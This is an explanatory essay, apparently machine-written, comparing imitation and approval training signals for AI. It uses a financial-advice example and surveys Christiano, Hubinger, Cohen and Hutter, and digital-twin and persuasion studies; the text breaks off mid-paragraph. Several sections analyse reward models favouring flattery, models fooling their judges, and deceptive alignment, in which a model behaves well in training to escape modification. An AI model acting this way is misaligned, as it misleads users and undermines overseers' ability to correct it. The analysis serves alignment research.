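# Choosing between imitation and approval feedback for unevenly capable AI systems

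## The two training signals and the case neither fits

Imitation and approval are two sources of feedback for training an AI system on tasks where nobody can write down exactly what a good result is. An imitation signal rewards a model for matching what a demonstrator did, or would do, in the same situation. The demonstrator is usually a person, sometimes working with AI tools. An approval signal rewards a model for outputs or actions that a judge rates highly, and the judge may be a person or another model. Developers of language models use both, generally one after the other. The researcher Paul Christiano brought the question of when to use each signal into AI safety in the mid-2010s, in a series of posts carried by the website Arbital. He argued that the choice depends on what the system can do, and he noticed that neither signal suits one kind of system.

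Suppose a user tells an advice-writing model that she has saved $20,000 and wants to put all of it into a friend's restaurant, and asks for its opinion. A developer who chooses the imitation signal collects replies that experienced financial advisers wrote to similar letters, and trains the model to give such replies a high probability. Nobody scores the replies, and the model picks up the advisers' bad habits along with their knowledge. A developer who chooses the approval signal has the model write the replies, asks a judge to score them, and trains the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more probable. The judge has to recognise a good reply but doesn't have to be able to write one. This is the method's main attraction and also its weak point, because a reply that merely looks good to her earns the same score as one that is good.

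Outcome reward differs from both because it depends on a measured result, such as a passed test, and not on what anyone thinks of the action that led there. For the advice model, the result might be the user's net worth five years later. A thumbs-up from the user is approval, even though a computer counts it, because it expresses an opinion. Christiano illustrates the difference with chess in Arbital's *Approval directed agents*. An approval-directed player makes the moves its overseer thinks are good, while an optimal player makes good moves, including those whose point the overseer would miss. A chess game is decided within hours, but the restaurant may take years to fail and may fail through bad luck, so in practice the developer of an advice model has to choose between copying advisers and satisfying judges.

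### How developers train language models in 2026

Training starts with imitation. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) of existing text, so everyone who wrote that text serves as a demonstrator. In *How common is imitation?*, Christiano (2016) already called imitation a dominant paradigm in machine learning, because object-recognition systems copied human labellers and translation systems copied human translators.

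For the stages after pretraining, Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, distinguishes three lanes. Supervised fine-tuning trains on example replies, which is imitation again. Preference tuning trains against a learned judge. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains against a program, for instance a unit test or an exact-match check on a final answer, and so supplies outcome reward. (In reinforcement learning a model produces outputs, and training makes the better-rewarded ones more likely.)

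The learned judge is often a reward model. People rate or compare a sample of outputs, and the reward model learns from their judgments to predict how they would rate new ones. These predictions then serve as the reward. Most of the training therefore relies on predicted ratings, which contain the reward model's errors as well as the raters'.

Meta's report on a small open model, *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), describes all of these signals in one pipeline. In pretraining, a larger model, Muse Spark, takes the demonstrator's place. The developers recorded the 256 continuations to which Muse Spark assigned the highest probabilities at each token. For the first 95% of pretraining they trained the small model only to match that distribution, and for the last 5% they used the actual text. They later fine-tuned it on a mixture of human and synthetic data. After that they used on-policy distillation,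 in which the small model writes its own attempts and the larger one supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. This is also an imitation signal, because it rewards the small model for matching what the demonstrator would do. *On-policy Distillation with Verifiable Reward* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) points out that this guidance is dense but ignores whether the finished attempt is correct, which holds the student to the teacher's level. Meta's pipeline also includes reinforcement learning on reward models, automatic verifiers and task success together.

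The stages are not fully separate. Meta collected demonstrations from Muse Spark's reinforcement learning runs, some of which used human feedback, and kept the demonstrations whose reward passed a threshold. A model trained on them copies behaviour that earlier judges and checks selected. If the larger model had learned a way of pleasing raters, the copy could inherit it even if its own fine-tuning used no ratings.

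Developers can do without a judge when answers are easy to check. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the language model Mellum 2 was trained with verifiable rewards instead of human feedback because every prompt in the training set had an unambiguous programmatic check. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose noise could dominate the training signal. A survey, *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek used the test cases of coding problems in this way for its reasoning model R1, then returned to demonstrations and preferences in the final stages to improve the model's language.

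Rubrics blur the line between outcome reward and approval. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a model judge assesses one by one, and the results are combined into a single score. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning to open-ended tasks, but one that depends heavily on the quality of the verifier. *Kimi K2* (2025) combines automatic checks with a rubric reward in which the model evaluates its own outputs. A rubric for the restaurant letter might ask whether the reply mentions that the user could lose everything, which a model judge can check almost as reliably as a program could. If the next criterion is whether the reply is wise, the judge's score on it is an opinion, and the whole reward is best treated as an approval signal.

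Developers still train leading commercial models partly on approval feedback. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data from reinforcement learning as part of a text corpus of more than ten trillion tokens. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists public internet data, material from users and human trainers, and reinforcement learning that trains the model to reason before it answers.

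### A dial between imitation and approval

A policy is a model viewed as a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output in each situation. For simplicity, suppose the advice model has only two possible replies to the restaurant letter, a candid one that warns against putting in everything and a sycophantic one that endorses the plan. Sycophancy means endorsing a user's stated or implied view when it is false or unsound. Imitation training has produced a policy that writes the candid reply 80% of the time and the sycophantic one 20% of the time. Approval training starts from this policy, which is called the base policy.

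KL divergence measures how far one policy departs from another. For a new policy π and a base policy π_base it is

KL(π || π_base) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π_base(y) )

where the sum runs over the possible outputs y. In words: take the outputs that the new policy produces, ask how many times likelier each has become, and average the logarithms. The unit is the nat. If training moves the advice model from 80/20 to 50/50, the divergence is 0.5·ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5·ln(0.5/0.2), or about 0.22 nats. Swapping the two policies gives 0.19. The order can matter a great deal more than that. A model that always flatters is 1.61 nats from the base policy in the order above and infinitely far in the reverse order, because it never writes something that the base policy writes most of the time.

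The simplest way to add approval to a base policy is best-of-N, which requires no further training of the policy. A developer draws N outputs from the base policy, scores them with a reward model and keeps the one with the highest reward. Suppose the reward model gives the candid reply 0.6 and the flattering reply 0.8, because it learned from the ratings of judges who liked encouragement. With N = 4, the developer keeps a flattering reply unless all four draws are candid. Since the base policy is candid 80% of the time, all four are candid with probability 0.8⁴, or 41%. The user therefore sees flattery 59% of the time instead of 20%.

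Training against a reward model commonly balances the reward against the distance travelled:

maximise E[r] − (1/β) · KL(π || π_base)

Here E[r] is the average reward of the policy's outputs, the second term penalises moving away from the base policy, and β is the optimisation strength. (Many papers write β for the coefficient of the KL term, which is 1/β here, so a large β in those papers means weak optimisation.) The policy that maximises this expression multiplies the base policy's probability for each output by e^(βr), then rescales the results to sum to one. For the restaurant letter, the share of flattering replies rises from 20% under the base policy to 23% at β = 1, 65% at β = 10 and 99% at β = 30.

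So β sets the balance between imitation and approval. Near zero, the model stays with what it learned from the advisers, and large values approach pure approval-seeking. When β is large, the size of the judges' mistake hardly matters. Had the two ratings been 0.70 and 0.71, a large enough β would still have produced a model that nearly always flatters. Lowering β returns the model to its base policy, which will be a poor copy of the advisers if the model never learned to reproduce them well.

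### Christiano's rule and the awkward case

Christiano described imitation and approval, the two ends of this range, as separate designs. In Arbital's short definitions, an imitation learner takes the action the user would tell it to take, and an approval-directed agent takes the action the user would most approve of. The approval-directed agent estimates the rating the overseer would give each action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. The imitation learner, as described in Arbital's *Against mimicry*, predicts what the user would do and does that. This is appealing for safety because such a system "never does anything you wouldn't do".

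Both designs have only as much foresight as the user, but the user can have help from AI systems, so neither design has to stop at human level. Christiano argues in Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* that demonstrators who use AI systems can give demonstrations far beyond unaided human ability. He makes the parallel case for judges in Arbital's *Learn policies or goals?*, where a person and an AI system together evaluate the actions of a smarter AI system. A person who demonstrates or judges with such help is an amplified overseer.

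Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* bases the choice on how capable the system is. Approval seems especially appropriate for weak reasoners. Roughly, it goes wrong when a judge rates an output more highly than it deserves, and weak reasoners do little harm this way because they are unlikely to be able to fool the user. Imitation goes wrong when the copy differs from the original, so it seems appropriate for very powerful reasoners, who can successfully imitate human behaviour.

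Christiano then observes that practical systems are likely to be very powerful in some respects and subhuman in others. This is an uneven capability profile, and it allows for a system that can manipulate the user while being unable to imitate them. Setting the two abilities against each other gives four cases:

| | Unlikely to fool the judge | Able to fool the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Able to copy the demonstrator | Either signal will do | Imitation |
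| Unable to copy the demonstrator | Approval | The awkward case: neither signal is safe by itself |

The rule covers only two of the cells, bottom left and top right. As systems improve, they presumably move from the first towards the second. If the ability to copy develops first, a system passes through the top left, where either signal is a reasonable choice. If it learns to fool first, it passes through the bottom right, where neither signal fits, and it may stay there for a long time.

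There is some reason to expect that a model will be able to fool a judge before it can copy an adviser. Copying her means matching her across the whole range of letters she might receive, including the one where she notices from a stray remark that the restaurant's lease runs out next year. The model can fool a judge with just one reply per letter that scores better than it deserves, and confident, warm prose may be enough. Christiano did not make quite this argument, but he held that most realistic systems will be unable to mimic human performance exactly in any rich domain, and that imitating a person is often harder than reaching the same goal by other means. Failed imitation is not reliably harmless either. In one of his examples, a robot is too slow to stack blocks as a person does, and the closest it can get to the person's behavior is to fail every time.

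Commercial pressure also encourages developers to add approval feedback. In 2016, Christiano worried that imitation might stop working and that developers would then replace or augment it; he did not expect it to become dangerous. Approval is an obvious addition. If a model drafts mediocre copies of advisers' letters, its developer will want to add ratings precisely because the model has not learned to copy. Training usually follows this order, with demonstrations first and ratings afterwards.

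A single model can also fall in different cells of the table for different tasks. It may reproduce an adviser's standard letter about emergency savings almost perfectly but be unable to match her advice about the restaurant. The table is therefore more useful for classifying a task, given a particular demonstrator and judge, than a whole system.

Whether a developer should rely on the rule depends on several premises, all of them open to evidence:

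1. Copying and fooling are separate abilities, and someone can measure each of them. If they always rose together, one scale of strength would replace the table.
2. Some real systems are in the awkward case, for tasks that matter.
3. A model too weak to fool its judge learns nothing misleading from approval. This could fail without any cunning on the model's part. If judges simply like flattery, the reward favours it in the weakest model as well as the strongest.
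4. A nearly accurate copy behaves nearly as well as the demonstrator, so that small errors of imitation stay small in their effects.
5. The judge can tell good outputs from bad ones, alone or with AI help, on the tasks where the model is strongest.
6. An intermediate β keeps what is useful in each signal. It might instead combine a poor copy with a mild form of manipulation.

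## What each signal would teach a model that learned it perfectly

Suppose the advisers in the restaurant letter example write candid replies 80% of the time and flattering ones 20% of the time. A perfect imitator does the same, because the usual measure of imitation error is lowest only when the model gives each reply the same probability as the demonstrator does. A model that maximises approval perfectly flatters every time, because the ratings used earlier favour flattery. This is easy to work out because the example has only two possible replies, but a real model can write any text, and nobody knows which text the judges would rate most highly.

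Evan Hubinger, who was then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built a test on this difference. Hubinger's *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) treats outer alignment as the question whether people would like a model that really was trying to optimise what its training rewarded. His stricter version applies to a loss function, the number that training tries to make as small as possible. A loss function is outer aligned at optimum if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. For a loss L, the models in question are

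M* = { M : L(M) ≤ L(M′) for every model M′ }

and a single bad model in this set is enough to fail the test. An honest mistake doesn't count as failure. A perfect copy of an adviser who misjudges the restaurant trade still passes, because the adviser was trying to help.

The test may be impossible to pass if taken literally. Two models could write identical letters while one also tampers with the computer it runs on, and a loss that depends only on the letters would be the same for both. Hubinger responded by counting every channel through which a model can affect anything as part of its output.

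Hubinger considers the optimum, though no training run reaches it, because of Goodhart's law. This is the tendency of a measure to stop tracking what people want once someone optimises hard for it. A loss that works for today's models may fail when stronger models push it lower. If a model with the lowest possible loss would behave well, the measure at least can't diverge from the goal at that extreme. He grants that a model can still go wrong before reaching it.

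### A tree of people

Perfect imitation of an unaided person stops at human level, so Hubinger applies the test to people with AI help. Amp(M) stands for a person who can consult the model M when answering questions. In imitative amplification, the developer trains M to give the answers that Amp(M) gives. As M improves, it helps the person produce better answers for it to copy. The process settles when M answers every question as the person would with M's help.

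*Humans Consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2018) calls this end point HCH and describes it through a man named Hugh who has a question-answering machine. The machine answers as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh consults a copy of Hugh, who consults another copy, and so on. If Hugh were an adviser and received the restaurant letter, he might ask how many new restaurants close within five years, and what a small investor can recover if this one does. A copy of Hugh receives each question, splits it again if it is too hard, and passes an answer back up. Each branch of this tree of questions ends when a copy can answer without help. If every copy only forwarded its question, the tree would never end and no copy would do any work.

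In approval-based amplification, a person consults M and then rates M's answer, and the developer trains M to get the highest rating. Christiano calls the ideal result max-HCH. Hubinger points out that max-HCH doesn't produce the answer HCH would approve of most, because the assistants the person consults are trained in the same way. If she asks M whether a flattering reply is sound, M gives whatever answer she will rate most highly. At every level of the tree, a model trained to maximize approval therefore sits between one person and the next.

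Hubinger's case for imitation runs as follows:

1. As models become more capable, training brings them closer to the optimum of their loss, so it matters what the optimum is.
2. The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH, which consists entirely of people.
3. The developer chooses these people and their instructions, and a suitable group would be trying to do what people want.
4. The optimum of approval-based amplification is whatever wins the highest ratings. Nobody can describe it in advance, and a model may win ratings by manipulation.
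5. Imitative amplification therefore has the better claim to being outer aligned at optimum.

A judge might try to make an approval signal as safe as imitation by writing her own answer first and then rating how close the model's answer is to it. Hubinger doubted that this would work, because the judge still reads the model's answer before rating it, and reading it can change how she judges closeness. A program that measured the distance without anyone reading the answer would avoid this problem, but the developer would then be using an imitation signal.

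### What the demonstrator is free to do

William Saunders (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, questions whether imitation and approval feedback differ. He imagines a demonstrator who can choose her answer by any method. She could ask her assistants to score every possible answer, then give the one with the best score. With perfect learning and unlimited computation, a model that imitates her and a model trained to maximise the score directly would both give the top-scoring answer.

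A much smaller search shows the problem. Suppose an adviser has software that drafts 100 replies to the restaurant letter, each with a 20% chance of being flattering, and she sends the one her reward model scores highest (best-of-N with N = 100). The chance that all the drafts are candid is about two in ten billion, so she practically always sends flattery, and so does a model that imitates her perfectly.

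Wei Dai and Rohin Shah objected that Saunders was not describing imitation. If the demonstrator limits her search out of caution, a perfect imitator does too. Shah added that a developer who wanted imitation would train on the answers that the person and her assistants actually give. Saunders agreed that the developer could tell people to limit their searches, but he thought it might be hard to do this while keeping the system capable, and someone would first have to work out what a safe limited search looks like. The objection seems right about what "imitation" means, but Saunders's point still matters in practice, because copying protects against the dangers of approval only if the demonstrators themselves avoid hunting for the answer that scores best.

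### Doubts about HCH

A tree of well-meaning people could go wrong without any deliberate search. Suppose a copy far down the tree returns a stirring argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something. Everyone above has to decide whether to pass it on. The messages that travel furthest are the ones people find hardest to leave out, whether or not they are true, and a huge tree produces many candidates. Hubinger calls this danger memetic selection and hopes that developers can prevent it by controlling what the people do. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has raised a different worry, that people who each see one fragment of a problem may carry out a computation none of them understands, so their good intentions can't guide it.

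HCH's behaviour is also less definite than the argument suggests. One commenter asked Christiano about a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. A tree in which every copy returned this answer would satisfy the definition. Christiano agreed that the definition allows several solutions unless every chain of questions eventually ends, and that someone would have to rule out the bad ones.

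It is also unclear whether HCH could do anything useful. Developers could trivially make it safe by telling everyone to answer nothing but simple arithmetic. Christiano acknowledged that the more guarded the person is, the less capable the system becomes. A commenter asked him what a tree could achieve with ten levels, ten questions per person and one day for each person to think. If everyone used all their questions, that tree would contain about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years. Christiano guessed that it could do something like "go from no calculus to general relativity", but admitted that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day isn't enough even to become fluent in calculus. Hubinger thinks that careful instructions are more likely to leave HCH too weak than to leave it misaligned.

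### The turn to approval

Christiano and Ought, an organisation that ran experiments on whether people can divide up problems in this way, later moved from imitative to approval-based amplification. Wei Dai gave a second-hand account of their reasons, drawn mostly from emails with Christiano, Saunders and Hubinger. As he understood it, Christiano's main worry was that the amplified overseer would become more capable than any model the developer could train to copy her. The model then can't copy her exactly, and its closest copy may not be any good unless someone has a sophisticated measure of closeness. A model that can't follow the adviser's reasoning about the lease might reproduce only her tone, the length of her letters and some of her caveats.

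Wei Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify her demonstrations, as a teacher does, but no one replied to that suggestion. He also reported that Saunders found approval-based amplification easier to test with people. According to Dai, Saunders and presumably Christiano thought it could also be outer aligned. Saunders said he had not yet given a full argument for this, so Hubinger's worry about manipulated judges remained largely unanswered.

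The shift fits Christiano's earlier rule, because AI help makes a demonstrator harder to copy and should make a judge harder to fool. Both changes favour approval, even if the model being trained doesn't change.

### Whether a perfect copy of a person would be safe

Hubinger's argument also assumes that people are safe to copy if the developer chooses them well. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a similar claim in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They point out that no one has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. They argue that an imitation learner that took control and then let humanity die out would be easy to tell from a person and so would be a very poor imitation, whereas advanced imitation learners will probably imitate well.

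The first part of this argument is weaker than the second. No one has ever been able to take total control, so the fact that no one has done it is poor evidence of what people would do if they could. A commenter on the post *Just Imitate Humans?* similarly worried that people may not be safe in extreme or unusual circumstances, and that imitations of them may not be either. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), from the research organisation LawZero, warns that AIs with human-like drives and superhuman capabilities could be dangerous. The second part, that few people would accept extinction, is much harder to deny. But it is a claim about individuals, and HCH might combine the work of a billion copies, each of whom sees only a fragment. It could produce a plan that no single person would have thought of or agreed to.

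Cohen and Hutter devote most of their paper to rebutting six arguments that imitation learners are likely to cause catastrophe. David Krueger makes one of these arguments in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). He reasons that people plan, so a flexible model that copies their decisions should learn something like their planning process, but not exactly the right one. A person plans over a limited time and with limited ambition, and the model might infer a version without those limits. Cohen and Hutter say the danger arises because "achieve X" is often a simpler rule than "achieve X as a person would". They answer that the model has to account for all of its training data, and that no one in the data takes over the world to make sure of finishing a task. A rule under which people act like people in most contexts and like perfect optimisers in a few would be more complicated than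 the truth. If a better explanation of the data lies close to a bad one, further training should find the better one.

One of Krueger's own doubts was that mistakes in copying a person might be relatively harmless. In the comments on *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, he said he was thinking of systems that people might build in the coming decades, which he didn't expect to be indistinguishable from humans. Another commenter noted that Christiano's latest proposal had narrowed from imitating people in general to imitating a small part of their behaviour that a model could perhaps learn exactly.

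Yudkowsky's arguments concern planning inside the model. In 2008, he argued that to predict well, some part of the model must choose what to think about. It makes these choices with the goal of predicting accurately, and most goals are easier to reach with control of all available resources. Cohen and Hutter reply that this inner planner has only seen its choices affect the computation around it. The simplest belief that fits its experience is that they affect nothing else, so it has no reason to look for a way to influence the outside world. In 2023, Yudkowsky made the related point that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan. Cohen and Hutter answer that a plan does nothing until something carries it out. For example, a model may work out which emails would get a batch of computers manufactured without sending any of them.

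Hubinger and colleagues' (2019) argument about deceptive alignment is harder to dismiss. In their scenario, part of the model has its own goals but imitates people faithfully during training so that training leaves it alone, then acts on those goals after deployment. Such a model would be a perfect imitator on the training data. Cohen and Hutter doubt that this part of the model would come to believe it lives in a lasting world, since it can predict people well without that belief. They also expect training to gradually remove it and put its parameters to better use, because as long as it behaves, it only approves the output of the part that does the imitating, which is a trivial task. They concede that this argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's architecture, but note that the examples in the 2019 paper involve reinforcement learning, not imitation.

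These replies make a good case that catastrophe is not the likely result of imitation, which is all Cohen and Hutter set out to show. Their conclusion covers only systems trained purely to imitate, and they consider long-term planning agents trained by reinforcement learning a real threat to humanity. Most developers in 2026 add approval or outcome reward after imitation, so the conclusion does not cover their models.

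### Whether imitation can reach the highest capabilities

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn*, argues that imitation cannot produce a system that keeps learning as people do. His example is a deep Q-network, a program that learns to play the Atari game Breakout by repeatedly changing its weights, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. Suppose a transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, learns to predict the program's moves as the program improves over a million steps, and the developer then freezes the transformer's weights and has it produce its own moves. To copy the program's improvement as well as its play, the transformer would have to achieve with fixed weights what the program achieved by changing its weights a million times. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power could consider every possible algorithm,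 so it would find the program's learning algorithm and run it, whereas a real transformer ends up as the fixed network that comes closest to imitating the program.

Byrnes thinks a language model can imitate a typical person, whom he calls Joe, both as he is today and after a month of studying introductory category theory, a branch of mathematics. But he thinks it can't imitate the learning that happens during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to imitating someone who spends years building a new field.

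Some commenters objected that a language model can write notes to itself. Once it has written an explanation of a new concept, it can use that explanation in everything it writes later, and reinforcement learning could teach it to write explanations that help. Byrnes replied that the notes are just more text, and that a model that had not been trained on linear algebra would have to interpret the textbook again for every token it produced, in the limited number of steps in one pass through the network. He proposed keeping everything related to linear algebra out of a model's training data, then giving it the textbooks and asking it hard questions that go beyond them. He predicted that the model would fail, but at the time nobody had run the experiment.

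The achievements of leading models don't settle this dispute, because developers train those models with outcome reward as well as imitation. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues observe in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) that the field largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context, the text a model has in front of it. Byrnes considers this approach inadequate. One of his critics thought the highest capabilities might not require deeper learning than this, since a model that already knows the existing concepts of machine learning could automate a good deal of AI research.

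Byrnes doesn't rule out language models reaching superintelligence. But if he is right, a developer who wants a system that keeps learning has to add a procedure that keeps changing its weights. Whatever that procedure rewards will shape the model from then on, and neither Hubinger's argument about HCH nor Cohen and Hutter's about imitation applies to that procedure.

### Short of the optimum

Hubinger notes that imitative amplification leads to HCH only with infinite data, model size and training time. A real model will fall short, and it can score almost perfectly on the usual measure, average KL divergence, while failing badly where it matters. Suppose the advice model copies the advisers exactly on 999 letters out of 1,000. On the remaining letter, an adviser would always warn the client, but the model does so only 1% of the time. The KL divergence of the adviser's policy from the model's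 is ln(1/0.01) on that letter, or about 4.6 nats. Averaged over all 1,000 letters, it is about 0.0046 nats, which a developer could easily overlook.

The kind of error matters as well as the amount. Yudkowsky would be fairly comfortable with a copy of Christiano that behaved exactly like him but was five IQ points less intelligent. But if we knew only that people couldn't tell the copy from a human being, it might do any harm that people can't detect.

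Moderate approval training can also produce very different behaviour from approval's bad optimum. Consider a weaker advice model that writes nonsense 60% of the time, candid replies 32% of the time and flattering ones 8% of the time. As before, the reward model gives nonsense 0.1, candid replies 0.6 and flattering ones 0.8. With an optimisation strength of β = 4, nonsense falls to 14%, while candid replies rise to 55% and flattery to 31%. At β = 30, the model flatters 99% of the time. So some approval training gives this client many more candid replies than imitation alone, but a great deal of it gives her almost none. Whether she is better off overall at β = 4 depends on how much worse it is to receive flattery, which she may act on, than nonsense, which she will probably ignore.

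## Testing what a model can copy and how far it can sway people

To use Christiano's table, a developer has to find out, for each task, whether the model can copy the demonstrator and whether it can fool the judge. The developer can't learn either from an overall capability score, because leading models' abilities vary so much from task to task. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, was the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games. It did so in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models and scored 70.3% in the standard one, according to figures from ARC Prize quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. In the same month, Sarah Wang (2026) found in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* that the model did worse than chance at picking the better of two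 research proposals.

In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of research judgment. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten researchers in the field to score them from 1 to 5. The researchers scored alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test uses 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart, with strong confidence in both scores. The model has to pick the proposal that researcher preferred. Other researchers' scores agreed with the answer 77% of the time. The best model in the August paper, Claude Fable 5, picked correctly 60% of the time, and the worst about 41%.

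With only 92 pairs, someone guessing will score between 40% and 60% about nineteen times in twenty. A score somewhat below half therefore suggests that a model has no judgment on this task, not that its judgment is reliably backwards. The comparison with people is also rough. A commenter on the post announcing *TASTE* asked whether it was fair, since the researchers could discuss and revise their answers and the models could not. Before their discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so the 77% applies to the clearest cases.

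TASTE is a small test of copying in which the right answer is whichever of two proposals a particular person preferred. The models made fairly crude mistakes. Reversing the order of the two proposals moved some models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the question they had been written for, although the instructions said not to focus on this. Removing the question raised accuracy by 17 points on the 18 affected pairs. When Baig and colleagues added examples of researchers' earlier preferences, the models often relied on simple rules, such as favouring techniques the researcher seemed to like.

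Mowshowitz says Astra can solve extremely hard problems but finds it extremely hard to work out what the user wanted. He adds that it "seems very good at going after what an AI grader will regard highly". This is one commentator's impression, and high marks may be easier to get from an AI grader than from a person. But a model that fits the description would be in the awkward cell of the table, and its reasoning scores would not show this.

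### Passing for someone and copying someone

A model can pass for a human without being able to copy any particular one. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had people chat for five minutes with a person and a model at the same time and then say which was the person. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the person 73% of the time when its instructions gave it a character to play, and 36% of the time when they did not. A model can pass this test by writing like any believable human, even a reckless financial adviser. An imitation signal requires more, because the case for its safety is that the model does what the chosen demonstrators would do.

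In principle the training loss already measures how well a model copies. If a developer takes replies y that the demonstrators wrote and averages −ln π(y), the logarithm of the probability the model gave each one with its sign reversed, then

average loss = H + KL(demonstrators || π)

where H, the entropy, is the demonstrators' own unpredictability. For the advisers' 80/20 split between candid and flattering replies, H is 0.50 nats. A model that splits its replies evenly has a loss of 0.69, so its copying error is 0.19. The trouble is that a developer sees only the 0.69. To separate the two parts she would need many replies from the same advisers to the same letter, and with free text hardly any two would match.

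Researchers get around this by using questions with a few fixed answers. A digital twin is a model that receives one person's earlier answers and predicts how that person will answer new questions. A widely used dataset, Twin-2K-500, holds about 500 answers from each of 2,058 people in the United States, covering their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and willingness to pay for products. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), twins built from it reach an accuracy of 0.72. People don't always give the same answers when asked again, and relative to people's own consistency, the twins score 0.88.

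Many of the answers that make this look like a good copy are ones that most people share. Suppose 100 advisers rate two statements from 1 to 5, and nearly all of them give 5 to "clients should keep an emergency fund" and 1 to "clients should borrow to buy shares". A model that predicts 5 and 1 for everyone will track each adviser almost perfectly from one question to the next, but its predictions won't show which advisers think differently.

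*Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) therefore checks, for each question, whether the people whose twins gave high answers also gave high answers themselves. The correlation was 0.080 for models given no information about the person and 0.145 for models given a less detailed description. It was higher for full twins, but only about as strong as the correlation between height and intelligence.

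A developer can build this correction into her own test by measuring how far a model gets beyond the typical answer:

copying skill = (model − typical) / (self − typical)

Here "model" is the model's accuracy at predicting a person, "typical" is the accuracy of always predicting the most common answer, and "self" is the person's accuracy at repeating their own answers. The two figures for Twin-2K-500 imply that "self" is about 0.82. If "typical" were 0.65, a figure invented for illustration, the copying skill would be 0.07/0.17, or about 0.41, which is much lower than 0.88.

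Later studies have mostly found the same pattern. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could answer personality questionnaires as particular people would, using either text those people had written or their measured personality profiles. Many models stayed close to the population average, so their low average error didn't show that they had captured an individual. GPT-4 was the most convincing exception, though only for some traits. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) presents a system that makes explicit which of a person's earlier answers bear on a new one. The system carried over to 30 new people and 20 new products, but only within a task about prices, so this doesn't show that the twins would work on other subjects. The best guard against inflated results is to test on answers people gave later. *When Can Digital Personas Reliably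 Approximate Human Survey Findings?* (2026) does this for 6,276 members of a Dutch survey panel, building each persona from answers before 2023 and checking it against answers from 2023 onwards.

Free writing is harder to score, but the results are similar. In *Catch Me If You Can? Not Yet*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) gave models samples from more than 400 ordinary authors and had them imitate each author's style. The models came fairly close in news articles and emails, where convention determines much of the style, and did worse in blogs and forum posts. An adviser's standard letter about emergency savings is more like the news articles and emails, while her remarks about a friend's restaurant are more like the blogs and forum posts.

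Training a model to be a good assistant may make it worse at imitating people. *Synthetic Personalities* cites work on the Psych-201 benchmark in which post-training made models from several families less like people. Giving a chat model a persona to play didn't improve its predictions of individuals. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) found that better assistants were worse at simulating users, because real users are terse and reveal what they want bit by bit. When the researchers trained a model on the users' side of real conversations and had it talk to GPT-4o about mathematics and coding problems, GPT-4o's success rate fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. Post-training mixes approval with other signals, so neither result isolates the effect of ratings. But a developer who measures how well a model imitates people before approval training shouldn't assume that the result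 still holds afterwards.

Chess lets us test copying separately from strength, since engines have beaten every human for years. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young, Sen and colleagues, 2020) compared the engine Stockfish with Maia, a set of networks trained on millions of games by amateurs at particular levels. Maia predicted about half of the moves that players at those levels made, whereas Stockfish matched about four in ten at best. Stockfish was much stronger than the players, but that didn't enable it to predict their mistakes. *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Allie, a model that was trained on human games and then played people rated from 1000 to 2600. Its strength differed from theirs by 49 rating points on average. So with enough games to learn from, a machine can learn to play like a person of a given level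 and still fail to predict a large share of the moves one person chooses.

Given these results, Christiano's premise that most realistic systems can't mimic people exactly in a rich domain needs revising. It still holds if "exactly" means move by move or answer by answer. But the models of 2025 and 2026 copy the common part of human behaviour well and are weakest at whatever sets one person apart. For a letter that any competent adviser would answer the same way, the imitation signal may already be good enough. It is likely to fail on a letter where only one adviser in twenty notices the lease, and that adviser may be why the developer wanted expert demonstrations.

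### People against machines

The ability to fool a judge is harder to test directly, so most evidence comes from a related ability, persuasion. The most thorough study is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues), from the UK AI Security Institute and several universities. It first appeared in June 2026 and covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments.

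In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. A control group chatted with a model about a neutral subject. Nobody told the participants whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders, which included models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, were instructed to rely on information.

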